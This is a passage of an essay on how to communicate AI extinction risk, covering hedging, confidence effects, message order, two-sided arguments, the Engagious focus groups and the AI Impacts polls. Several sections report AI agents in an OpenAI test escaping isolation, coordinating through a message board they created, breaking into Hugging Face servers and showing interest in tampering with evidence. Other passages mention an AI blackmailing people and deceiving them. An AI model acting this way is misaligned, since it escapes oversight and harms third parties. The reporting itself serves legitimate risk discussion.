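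These reviewers mostly took the danger seriously already, so their reactions don't show how the title affects other readers. Sceptics expect more proof of a claim stated with certainty. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book makes an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because nobody can yet settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Those open questions are a much stronger objection to near certainty than to an estimate of 20%, which already allows for them.

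Alexander notices that each side in this argument has concluded that the message it believes is also the best publicity. That coincidence should make everyone involved suspicious. Moderates think a moderate message preserves their access to government and industry, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and ready for a blunt one.

### Why confidence persuades

Psychology offers some support for Soares. Adults tend to find confident speakers more believable than hesitant ones, according to Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020). People use a speaker's confidence as a shortcut for judging how much the speaker knows, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*.

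Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which students judged two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that matched the results reasonably well, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, who they thought knew more. In the experiment that tested perceived accuracy, they also thought this adviser had been right more often.

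*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined what happens when people find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. In the second, with 377 participants, one group never learned how accurate the advice was.

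| What participants learned | Credibility of confident adviser (1–5) | Credibility of unconfident adviser (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Adviser was wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence raised advisers' ratings until people saw that it was misplaced, and then it lowered them. Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their guesses towards the advice, and there the reversal did not appear. When people could see the adviser's record, how far they moved depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference. When they couldn't, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser and 60% towards an unconfident one.

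Another group could trade one of their lottery tickets for information about the adviser's accuracy. Over five photographs, people with an unconfident adviser did so 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. Sounding sure apparently makes people less inclined to check, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the public to examine the argument about AI.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems very certain. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert by being surer of some than of others, even if this lowers their average confidence. The book does this when it describes the outcome as an easy call and the method as unknown, but its title can't because it makes only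 one prediction.

### Crying wolf

The public may also lose patience with confident warnings if no disaster comes. Joslyn and LeClerc's experiments on weather forecasts, which Teigen reviews, found that people trusted a single predicted value less than a range. But that result is about a forecast's precision, not false alarms.

The photograph study comes closer to testing the effect of crying wolf. After being wrong five times, the inaccurate advisers gave correct advice on five more photographs, without stating how confident they were. People moved only about 54% of the way towards this advice, compared with 84% for advisers who had been right before. Past errors therefore made people discount good advice, but past overconfidence didn't make them discount it significantly more. If this carries over to AI, a campaigner who confidently makes a wrong prediction would lose influence mostly because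 it was wrong, though the overconfidence would also hurt their reputation.

Some predictions about AI and related dangers have been wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is true, but readers who can't judge the arguments themselves have little to go on except the record of past predictions.

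Alexander thinks people are already tired of warnings about other subjects. Readers hear that falling sperm counts, vanishing insects or collapsing birth rates will change everything. They can't investigate each claim, so they wait for firmer evidence. Waiting has prevented many drastic responses to disasters that never came, but it also left countries unprepared when COVID-19 spread beyond China. If Alexander is right, a confident tone does little to make warnings about AI stand out, since warnings about other disasters are confident too.

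The effect of revising a forecast date is largely unknown, though it might be expected to do the most damage. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, updated its timelines and now expects AI that can match an AI laboratory's research staff sometime in 2027. Wennerberg responded the next day with an essay that calls the forecasters "prophets of doom". Wennerberg's complaint is that people who expect an apocalypse shouldn't sound so calm, and it has nothing to do with missed dates. One blogger's reaction isn't enough to show how the public responds to a revised date.

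#### What feedback could an extinction forecast receive?

If someone builds superintelligence and everyone dies, nobody will be left to confirm that the forecasters were right. If nobody builds it, perhaps because the warning worked, the forecast stays untested. People will learn about the forecast's accuracy only if someone builds superintelligence and humanity survives, in which case the forecasters were probably wrong.

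In that last case, a confident forecast has the advantage of being easier to test than a cautious one. Suppose one person gives a 95% probability that superintelligence would kill everyone, and another gives 5%. If someone builds it and humanity survives, the result favours the second person's forecast by 19 to 1. The same outcome would hardly distinguish a forecast of 10% from one of 1%. So "everyone dies" is in principle a very testable claim, but testing it would require building the superintelligence that the people making it want to prevent.

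Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case for doom can't be tested. They have an interest in the answer, because they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their objection has some force for the years before superintelligence. Gruning and Krueger note that confidence does not indicate accuracy where feedback is noisy, late or hard to obtain. Extinction forecasts are an extreme case of this. Readers will probably still reward confidence, as participants did when they never saw the adviser's record. A campaigner can exploit this for years without being found out, so whether to do it is a question of honesty more than of tactics.

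### Warnings buried in qualifiers

Cautious writers face the complaint that they don't seem to mean what they say. Wennerberg finds the protesters whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL" the most relatable people in the debate, because nobody could doubt that they mean it. Wennerberg also cites the *New York Times* reporter Joe Bernstein, who wondered what sort of mind believes that the apocalypse is imminent and responds with a long, carefully worded post.

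Some of this caution is euphemism, which writers can remove without making a forecast any more certain. The AI 2027 website describes AI releasing biological weapons, killing most people within hours and hunting down the survivors with drones. But a commenter on Soares's essay says that in interviews the scenario's authors often fall back on phrases such as "it could move against humans". The update that Wennerberg read says only that "we're in a very bad position" if AI starts improving itself. "There is a 10% chance that AI kills nearly everyone" is blunter than "AI may well move against humans", even though it probably states a lower chance.

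The complaint about calmness is less reasonable when it treats calm as evidence of insincerity, since doctors discuss fatal illnesses calmly every day. But listeners do use a speaker's manner as evidence, so if a researcher describes a 20% chance of mass death in a routine tone, some will probably conclude that the researcher doesn't mean the number seriously.

### Honest and self-protective hedges

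A hedge is honest if it tells readers about a doubt the writer has, and self-protective if its main use is to make the writer harder to blame or mock. The same word can be either. "Risk" is the right word for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2%, but Soares dislikes "risks" when a speaker thinks disaster is the likely outcome, because it lets them "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday".

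A writer can test a hedge by deleting it and asking whether they still believe the sentence. Someone who estimates a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone would reject the sentence "AI will kill everyone", so it needs a qualifier. If the same person believes the race to superintelligence is reckless but writes "some might argue that the race to superintelligence is reckless", the phrase "some might argue" only protects the writer.

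By this test, the book's title is close to honest for its authors. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the probability of extinction at around 95 to 99%, so adding "probably" would acknowledge only a small doubt. The title's omission of the qualifier about current techniques matters more. The same title would be false coming from Alexander, whose own estimate is below 25%.

Deleting the hedge won't catch a writer who hides a strong belief behind a weak but true statement, such as "we can't rule out a catastrophe" when they expect one. Comparing what the writer tells different audiences can help. A writer who tells colleagues 40% and tells senators "we can't rule it out" is protecting something other than accuracy. Soares gives a related example, in which someone who thinks the chance is large asks listeners to care about the danger even if they consider it very unlikely. This modest-sounding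 appeal can leave listeners with a much lower estimate than the speaker's, and it resembles the many far-fetched appeals that people have learned to ignore.

A writer who hedges honestly can usually say what the doubt is about. One commenter, discussing the matter from the viewpoint of a 25% risk, refused to say that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. The commenter gave the example of Iranian leftists who argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end, and then saw what replaced it. That is a real doubt about the remedy. But another commenter pointed out that people with such doubts often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, and leave out that they would stop if they could. Outsiders then hear an honest hedge about the remedy, but not what these people think of the danger.

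A hedge's effect on trust also depends on whose uncertainty it describes. Teigen reports that people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". A writer can abuse this by presenting personal ignorance as a fact about the world. "Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence" is fair only if the writer has looked into it.

Consider an invented sentence by someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20%:

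> Some experts have suggested that advanced AI may potentially pose certain risks, although much remains uncertain.

A person who believed 1% could have written this, and so could one who believed 99%. A more honest version would be:

> I think there is about a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050. I could easily be wrong, mainly because nobody knows whether today's safety training will work on systems smarter than we are. But even if the chance is only 10%, no company should be allowed to take that risk.

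The doubt is still there, and readers can now see where it comes from. The last sentence has no hedge because the writer would judge the companies the same way at either figure.

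## Whether the conclusion or the evidence should come first

Someone who writes "I think there is about a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" and then explains why has put the conclusion first. The same writer could begin with the reasons and end with the 20%. Order involves three separate questions:

1. Should the main claim come before or after the support for it? Putting it at the start is *conclusion-first order*.
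2. Should the strongest argument come first or last?
3. Should familiar harms come before unfamiliar ones? An *escalating order* moves from present harms, such as job losses, to larger and less familiar future ones, such as extinction.

Whether to state the conclusion first is a separate choice from whether to build from milder risks to more severe ones. A talk could do both by opening with "AI could kill everyone" and then working up from job losses to break-ins by AI agents to the loss of human control.

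### Why news stories start with the conclusion

Reporters usually put the most important fact in the headline and first paragraph, then the details that support it, then the background. Journalists call this the *inverted pyramid*. Readers who stop after one paragraph still know what happened, and an editor short of space can cut from the bottom.

Campaigners often do the same. The home page of the campaign group ControlAI, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". Directly below is the remedy, a ban on developing superintelligent AI. A visitor who leaves after five seconds knows what ControlAI fears and what it wants. (If the headline refers to the 2023 statement, it exaggerates in the same way as the press release did.)

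The inverted pyramid, which puts the main fact first, suits news because readers rarely doubt a fact such as a warehouse fire. But many readers find a headline about extinction absurd, and they haven't yet seen any reason to believe it.

Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*, propose that people update their judgment with each new piece of information, and that a message's overall effect is the judgment they hold when they stop. On this account, a doubter who closes the page after the headline leaves with the opinion the headline alone produced. Linne and colleagues say this part of their theory still needs a proper test, but evidence is unlikely to persuade readers who stop before they reach it.

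Doubters who do read on may still judge the evidence by their first impression. In an earlier experiment that Linne and colleagues describe, people read moderately strong arguments for a local traffic project. They found the arguments more convincing if they first learned that these came from a majority rather than a minority. The source made no difference when they learned it only after reading.

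By analogy, readers who have already decided that a warning is fearmongering may see a report about misbehaving AI as more fearmongering. This bias arises when evidence is ambiguous, so it should affect how they interpret speculation about future systems more than how they interpret a documented break-in.

### Leaving the conclusion unstated

A writer who fears losing doubters might go further and never state the conclusion. In *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect*, O'Keefe lists reasons why this is tempting. Every explicit claim gives the audience something to object to. Spelling out the obvious can insult people, and a pushy recommendation can make them do the opposite. People may also believe a conclusion more firmly if they work it out themselves.

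The evidence mildly favors stating the conclusion explicitly. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports O'Keefe's analysis of 17 experiments that compared messages with and without an explicit conclusion. Messages that stated the conclusion were slightly more persuasive, and Cruz found a similar result in a separate meta-analysis, reported in *Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of Implicit and Explicit Conclusions* (1991). O'Keefe found no sign that the advantage depended on the audience's education or on whether it already agreed. That matters for AI risk because campaigners would be most tempted to take an indirect approach with doubters.

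The table shows the same comparison and four related ones, using O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures. The last column gives the range in which a new study's result would plausibly fall.

| Choice | Studies | Average advantage (correlation) | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion stated, not omitted | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Specific recommendation, not a general one | 18 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
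| Sources of information named, not omitted | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Arguments spelled out, not implied | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| More evidence, not less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Stating the conclusion helps slightly on average, but a new study could plausibly find a sizeable effect in the wrong direction. Of these five choices, only the amount of evidence helps reliably.

None of these experiments used warnings about AI, but one exception in the research suggests that leaving the conclusion out of such warnings is especially risky. According to *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010), explicit conclusions gave no advantage in advertisements, probably because everyone knows the conclusion is "buy this product". The conclusion of an AI warning is much harder to guess. For example, someone who reads that AI agents hacked a company could easily conclude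 that the company needs better passwords.

These studies tested the effect of stating a message's conclusion, but not the effect of where it appears. O'Keefe and Hoeken's 30 design choices don't include order. So a writer who puts the evidence first has good reason to state the conclusion eventually, but the results don't favour putting it either before or after the evidence.

### When two sides speak

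The classic research on order mostly concerns disputes. A *primacy effect* occurs when the side that speaks first has more influence, and a *recency effect* when the side that speaks last does. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale studied both in the 1950s, according to *Primacy/Recency Effects*. Many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither.

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could explain part of the confusion. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited transcripts from a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer to group each side's material together. People received the two sides either back to back or a week apart, then gave their opinion either immediately or a week later.

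| Time between the two sides | Opinion given immediately | Opinion given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | No clear effect | Advantage for the first side |
| One week | Advantage for the second side | No clear effect |

Forgetting largely explains why timing affects which side has the advantage. As an invented example, suppose people remember all of a message right after hearing it, 40% after a week and 30% after two weeks. If the two sides speak a week apart and people decide immediately after the second, they remember 40% of the first side's case and all of the second's. If they decide a week later, they remember 30% and 40%, so the second side has lost most of its advantage. When the sides speak back to back, people forget both cases over the same period, and a small lasting benefit from going first can show up once neither is fresh.

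The effect of order also depends on the audience's interest in the topic. *Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (Haugtvedt and Wegener, 1994) reports two experiments that varied the order of two opposing messages and how much the topic affected participants personally. The first message had more influence on people's final judgment when the situation encouraged careful thought, and the second had more when it didn't. A likely reason is that attentive people form an opinion early and use it to argue with what comes next, while inattentive people go with what they heard last.

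If these results carry over to AI, a campaigner who debates a company's lobbyist before an attentive committee should ask to speak first, especially if the vote is a week away. On a television programme that people half-watch, speaking last is probably better. But most people hear about AI from many sources over many months, and no experiment with two messages resembles that very closely.

This research is also of little help in deciding whether a single writer should put the conclusion or the evidence first. The experiments used competing messages, whereas a conclusion and its evidence are meant to support each other.

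### The strongest argument

The *Institutio Oratoria*, Quintilian's Roman textbook of rhetoric, suggests that a speaker open with a strong argument, save the strongest for the end and hide the weak ones in the middle, because the opening should move the judge and the ending should force a decision. But it says that a defendant's speaker should usually deal with the most serious point first, because otherwise the judge will keep thinking about it.

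Modern research suggests that the order hardly matters. LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Message* quotes O'Keefe's textbook, which says that any average benefit from building up to the strongest argument is "likely so small as to be negligible".

A small experiment by Linne and colleagues allows a rough check. They gave 206 people, mostly students, four arguments each about abolishing cash. Among people who read only favourable and neutral arguments, attitudes averaged 4.46 out of seven when the strongest argument came second and 4.29 when it came last. With only about 26 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. They designed the experiment for a different purpose, to test how people react when an argument clashes with the one before it.

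If order makes so little difference to people who read everything, writers should choose it for those who don't. A reader who stops after one argument should have seen the best one. Linne and colleagues also cite research in which people expected a one-sided message to begin with its most important argument, so they gave the first argument extra weight. The extra weight disappeared when they learned that the order was random. Both points favour putting the strongest evidence ahead of the rest, whether or not the conclusion comes before it.

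### The Engagious focus groups

The most relevant test of an escalating order for AI comes from focus groups that Engagious, an opinion research firm, held on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. They were *dial tests*, in which people turn a dial or move an on-screen slider to show how they feel about a message from moment to moment as they watch or listen to it. Software plots the average of their settings over time, and researchers then ask participants why they reacted as they did.

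Engagious promotes this method as a way to learn why a message did or didn't move people. It is good at finding a sentence that loses an audience, but much worse at separating the effect of the sentence from the effect of its position, because people react to the fifth minute with the first four in mind.

The final script had four steps:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
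2. Emerging problems: the OpenAI model that escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Regulation: government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centres.

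Engagious hypothesized that a script would earn enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risks if it first addressed people's existing concerns. In July this approach fell short with conservatives, who were unmoved by the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei.

In the August groups, the Hugging Face story replaced those warnings and was far more convincing. Engagious concluded that the message had needed a real example of harm, a need it had not foreseen.

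#### What the change between rounds can show

The escalating order was part of the plan from the start, and Engagious never tested another one, so the results can't show whether the order helped. If anything, the July result suggests that working up from familiar harms is not enough, since people can agree that AI threatens jobs and still see no reason to think it threatens their lives.

The Hugging Face story is a better candidate, but other things changed too:

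- The August script openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may be why participants mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.
- "AI is dehumanizing" replaced "AI is making people dumber", which had done badly because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber.
- Engagious did not randomly assign people to the July or the August script, so the groups may have differed from the start.

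Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or report any dial scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was or whether a few talkative participants produced it.

The story may have worked both because it gave people evidence and because it removed three messengers they may have distrusted. Amodei himself, quoted by Willison (2026), blames the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. That could explain why conservatives were unmoved by warnings from company heads, but liberals found the same warnings fairly convincing, so they would have to distrust those companies less.

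Alternatively, the story may have worked because it broke up the large jump from job losses to human extinction with a step in between, where an AI model has already escaped and deceived people. If so, the order matters, but only once the message contains a believable middle step.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to one of four scripts, which would either include or omit the Hugging Face story and put the catastrophic claim either at the start or after the present harms. About 3,140 people would be enough to detect an average effect of d = 0.1 for either choice, because everyone contributes to both comparisons. Finding out whether the story works better in one order than the other would take several times as many people.

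#### Other reactions

Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about present and future problems. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so a treaty does not appeal only to the left.

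Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, and they rejected the idea that AI could be an endlessly patient tutor for children. So the safety script may have done well partly because the alternative was weak.

#### What the Hugging Face break-in is evidence for

The break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence, so writers should be careful about what they claim it supports. In an OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the web, but they created a message board to communicate. Some 700 took part in the break-in and ran code on Hugging Face's servers. One in five showed interest in tampering with evidence, according to the summary on MIRI's *Do not accept* website.

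This shows that AI agents can get out of a test environment and work together on something their developers didn't want, but not that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

A writer can still use the incident honestly by arguing that agents broke out even though their goal was trivial, and that more capable agents could do more damage for equally trivial reasons. Unlike "AI has already turned on us", this account is true, though it takes one more sentence.

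### Starting from common ground

In its guide, the Center for AI Safety recommends that conversations escalate, starting with values that everyone shares, such as wanting cars that don't blow up and medicines without unexpected side effects. Next come real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that fooled executives. The Center calls it "a small step" from there to point out that future systems will be far more capable and the stakes much higher.

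Engagious's July groups suggest that the step isn't always small. The guide recommends using real incidents, as the August script did, but some incidents are more useful than others. A deepfake fraud involves people misusing AI, so it does little to prepare someone for the idea that AI could act against everyone's wishes. Another of the guide's examples, an AI that blackmails people despite its safety training, is much closer to that idea.

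The guide tells readers to listen first, because the other person's worries may lead naturally to the larger ones. Someone who fears unemployment may really fear losing control over their life, which is also what people fear from AI takeover. Worries about biased systems may reflect a concern that AI won't learn what people want it to. This advice works only in person, because the writer of an advertisement or article can't ask readers what worries them and has to guess.

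Recent experiments on homeopathy suggest that asking people for a judgment between two texts may matter more than the order of the texts. The three experiments, run in Germany with 1,124 believers in homeopathy, used a short text describing individual studies that supported homeopathy and another explaining the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. Between the texts, people rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was.

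Those who first read the studies that supported their view were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that homeopathy doesn't work than those who first read the consensus. Apparently, people who had just called the research trustworthy found it harder to dismiss when it contradicted their view. In the third experiment, the order made no clear difference for people who were not asked to rate how trustworthy the research was.

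So starting with something the audience already accepts may achieve little unless people also commit themselves to it. A speaker warning about AI might ask, "Do you think companies should test these systems properly before selling them?" and wait for an answer before going further. The analogy is loose, because the homeopathy texts contradicted each other and the steps of an AI warning shouldn't.

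The technique also resembles the *foot-in-the-door* method, in which a salesperson secures a small yes to get a larger one. LibreTexts calls that method deceptive and manipulative. A speaker can avoid this problem by saying at the start where the argument is going: "I'm worried about something much bigger than job losses, but let me start there." This probably loses only a little of the advantage of delay, because the listener still hasn't heard a claim to reject.

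The Center has not always followed its own advice. Its 2023 statement mentions extinction in the first six words. That makes some sense, because the signers had credibility that a stranger would lack, and journalists needed a headline.

### The *Do not accept* campaign

MIRI's November 2026 campaign takes nearly the opposite approach in its film, but its website follows an approach close to the Center's. The campaign's theme is the terms and conditions people accept without reading.

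rcc, who criticised the film on the forum LessWrong for giving no reason to fear superintelligence, compared it to an advertisement saying that scientists are trying to kill you, with a web address for anyone who wants to know more.

rcc found no definition of superintelligence on the website either, and guessed that many viewers would confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.

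Two other forum members defended the campaign. Caleb Biddulph thought films like *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. Seth Herd argued any advertising is better than none, because silence suggests that few people care. rcc agreed emotion is a good way to start, but said most people judge AI by bad helpdesk chatbots, which makes *The Terminator* seem very far away.

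Nobody in the exchange had data, and the Engagious groups offer only a little. Participants mentioned several science fiction films, so the idea was familiar to them, as Biddulph would expect. But the script itself had brought up science fiction and described a real break-in, so the groups don't show that viewers of MIRI's film would make the connection unprompted. Most participants had not known about the break-in beforehand, which counts against relying on viewers to supply the missing reason, though more people may have heard of it by November.

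The website is much better organised than the film. In early December 2026 it listed the terms that AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for, in this order:

1. AI systems are already escaping human control, with the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
2. Nobody understands how they work.
3. The companies keep breaking their safety commitments.
4. "This will very likely kill everyone."
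5. The companies can't stop, because someone else might build it first.

A visitor therefore reads about a real incident and two reasons for distrust before reading about extinction. This order puts the evidence first and escalates from there, which answers part of rcc's complaint.

The support for the fourth item is the weak point because it starts with the 2023 statement, which gives no probability. A doubter who has followed the argument that far and checks the quotation has good reason to stop trusting the argument.

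For most of the audience, the order of the whole campaign is what matters. People see the claim first, in the film, and see the evidence only if they click through to the website. Newspapers also put the conclusion first, but their supporting evidence begins one line below the headline, so the gap between claim and evidence is much smaller. Spending ten seconds of the film on the break-in would close most of the campaign's gap.

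### The same five sentences in two orders

Here is a short warning with its conclusion first. The 10% is invented.

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. In July 2026, around 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing those agents and had meant to keep them off the internet. No AI company can yet check reliably what its systems are trying to do, yet AI companies are racing to build systems far more capable than any human.

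Moving only the first sentence produces the evidence-first version:

> In July 2026, around 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents and had meant to keep them off the internet. No AI company can yet check reliably what its systems are trying to do. Yet AI companies are racing to build systems far more capable than any human. I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050.

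The version that starts with the conclusion is better for a journalist looking for the main point, an official with one minute to spare, or anyone who already takes the danger seriously and wants to know how large the writer thinks it is. These readers can see at once what the break-in is supposed to be evidence for.

The version that puts the evidence first is better for a doubter who is willing to read a paragraph. Even if that reader rejects the 10% figure, they have learned about the break-in without first deciding that the writer is a crank. But anyone who stops halfway will think the message is about computer security.

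A rough calculation shows what the writer is trading. Suppose 10% of doubters stop after any ordinary sentence, but half stop after the extinction claim if it comes with no support. (These figures are invented too.)

| Version | Doubters who see the claim | Doubters who read all five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion first | 100% | 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 36% |
| Evidence first | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% | 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% |

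With these figures, putting the evidence first nearly doubles the number of doubters who get the whole argument, but a third of all doubters never reach the conclusion. The advantage disappears if people are no more likely to leave at the conclusion than at any other sentence, which is probably the case for an audience that is already worried.

A writer who can't choose the audience could put the claim in the third sentence, after the two about the break-in. About 81% of the doubters would then see it, and those readers would already know that something similar had happened.

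## Whether to include the arguments against

Neither version of the five-sentence warning mentions a reason to doubt it, but some readers will already have one. They may have heard, for example, that AI systems learn from human writing and so understand what people value. Those readers have to guess how the writer would answer it.

Persuasion researchers call such a warning *one-sided*. A *two-sided message* also presents arguments against its own conclusion. It is *refutational* if it answers them and *nonrefutational* if it leaves them standing. Here are all three, built from one invented warning:

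| Type | Text |
|---|---|
| One-sided | "No company can reliably control what its AI systems try to do. A system much smarter than people could turn against us." |
| Two-sided, objection left standing | The same, plus: "Some researchers reply that AI systems learn from human writing, so they understand what people value." |
| Two-sided, objection answered | Both of the above, plus: "But a system can understand what people value without caring about it." |

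### Answering an objection or only mentioning it

Mike Allen, a communication researcher, pooled experiments on the three types in *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991). Messages that answered objections were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that mentioned objections without answering them. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, compared the types directly and found the same ranking. They used 17 different messages, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single topic.

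Including the arguments against makes only a small difference to how persuasive a message is. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports the results of O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis. Messages that raised objections and answered them were more persuasive than one-sided messages (r = 0.08, d of about 0.16, 42 studies), while messages that raised objections without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages (r = -0.05, d of about -0.10, 65 studies).

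These two results cancel out when averaged together. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 107 studies of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, and found an average correlation of −0.002. What matters is whether a message answers the objections it mentions, so a campaigner who saw only this average would wrongly conclude that mentioning objections makes no difference.

Even the better option is unreliable. For the two types of two-sided message combined, a new study's correlation could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. Looking at a particular kind of message or audience seldom narrows the range enough to predict the direction of the effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 such averages across all the design choices they reviewed, and 90 had ranges that included both negative and positive values.

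According to the *discounting hypothesis*, people trust an advocate less if the advocate seems to be hiding the other side, so acknowledging the other side makes the advocate more credible. Allen's pooled results fitted this hypothesis better than the idea that the effect of including opposing arguments depends on how favourable the audience already is. The results didn't fit that second idea, which is a version of what campaigners might expect, that supporters prefer a one-sided message and doubters a two-sided one.

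Leaving an objection unanswered probably makes the writer look fairer but also gives readers a reason to disagree, which would explain why the added credibility doesn't make the text more persuasive. Dries and colleagues found a similar split in their experiments on extreme weather, where doubters trusted a text more when it admitted uncertainty but believed its claim less.

### Objections that readers will meet later

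Most experiments measure opinions straight after reading, before anyone has argued back, which makes one-sided messages look more effective than they are. Someone who reads a one-sided warning about AI may read a few days later that the whole idea is marketing by AI companies, and have no reply.

In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can be protected against opposing arguments in roughly the way a vaccine protects against a disease. In this method, called *inoculation*, a message presents a weakened form of an objection and refutes it, which makes readers harder to sway when they meet the objection at full strength.

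Pooled experiments support the basic idea. The protection worked equally well against objections the message had mentioned and those it hadn't, so a writer needn't anticipate every objection. It lasted through a moderate delay but weakened after about two weeks. Contrary to one part of the theory, making people feel that their opinion was under threat did not significantly increase their resistance.

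Two weeks of protection is short for AI, because the public argument has gone on for years and a single advertisement can't protect readers for that long. Inoculation therefore suits an organisation that writes to the same readers every week better than one that reaches them once.

### The AI Impacts polls

The closest test with arguments about AI was informal. In 2024 AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, ran four polls of the American public, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main poll.

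Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one of eleven short texts. Ten were arguments for AI risk, and the eleventh, a control, was an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants said whether they understood the text and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Then they estimated the risk again.

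AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

At first, people who read the arguments lowered their estimates of the risk much more often than they raised them, even though they often called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts came to suspect that the cause was the counterarguments it had listed, without answers, under each argument. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

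| Version | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 17.5% (7) | 30% (12) | 52.5% (21) |
| Main poll, without them (about 500 people) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

About the same share of people raised their estimates in both versions, but in one version many people who might otherwise have left theirs unchanged lowered them.

The fall is probably not a fluke, even with only 40 people. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1.3% of the time. The evidence for a rise in the main poll is weaker despite the larger sample, because chance would produce a gap as large as 20% against 15% about 7% of the time. In that poll, the average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points among people who read a real argument.

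However, the people who saw the counterarguments and those who didn't took part in different polls and were not randomly assigned. The polls may also have differed in other ways.

#### How people gave their answers

One such difference could be how people entered their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25%. Sliders produced more changes in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. If the polls with counterarguments used sliders more often, that would explain why so many people changed their answers, but not why most of the changes were downward.

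People also gave much lower estimates with the buttons, before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thinks that seeing buttons for "below 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers feel more acceptable. The options on the screen evidently influenced the answers, which complicates quoting public estimates of extinction risk.

Even the 1.3 points depend on how AI Impacts averaged button presses with typed numbers. It converted each button's range into something like its geometric mean, which for 5 to 25% is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, rather than the ordinary midpoint of 15%. The median estimate across everyone was also 11%, against an average of 24%, so the median respondent may have pressed the 5 to 25% button.

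#### The text about music

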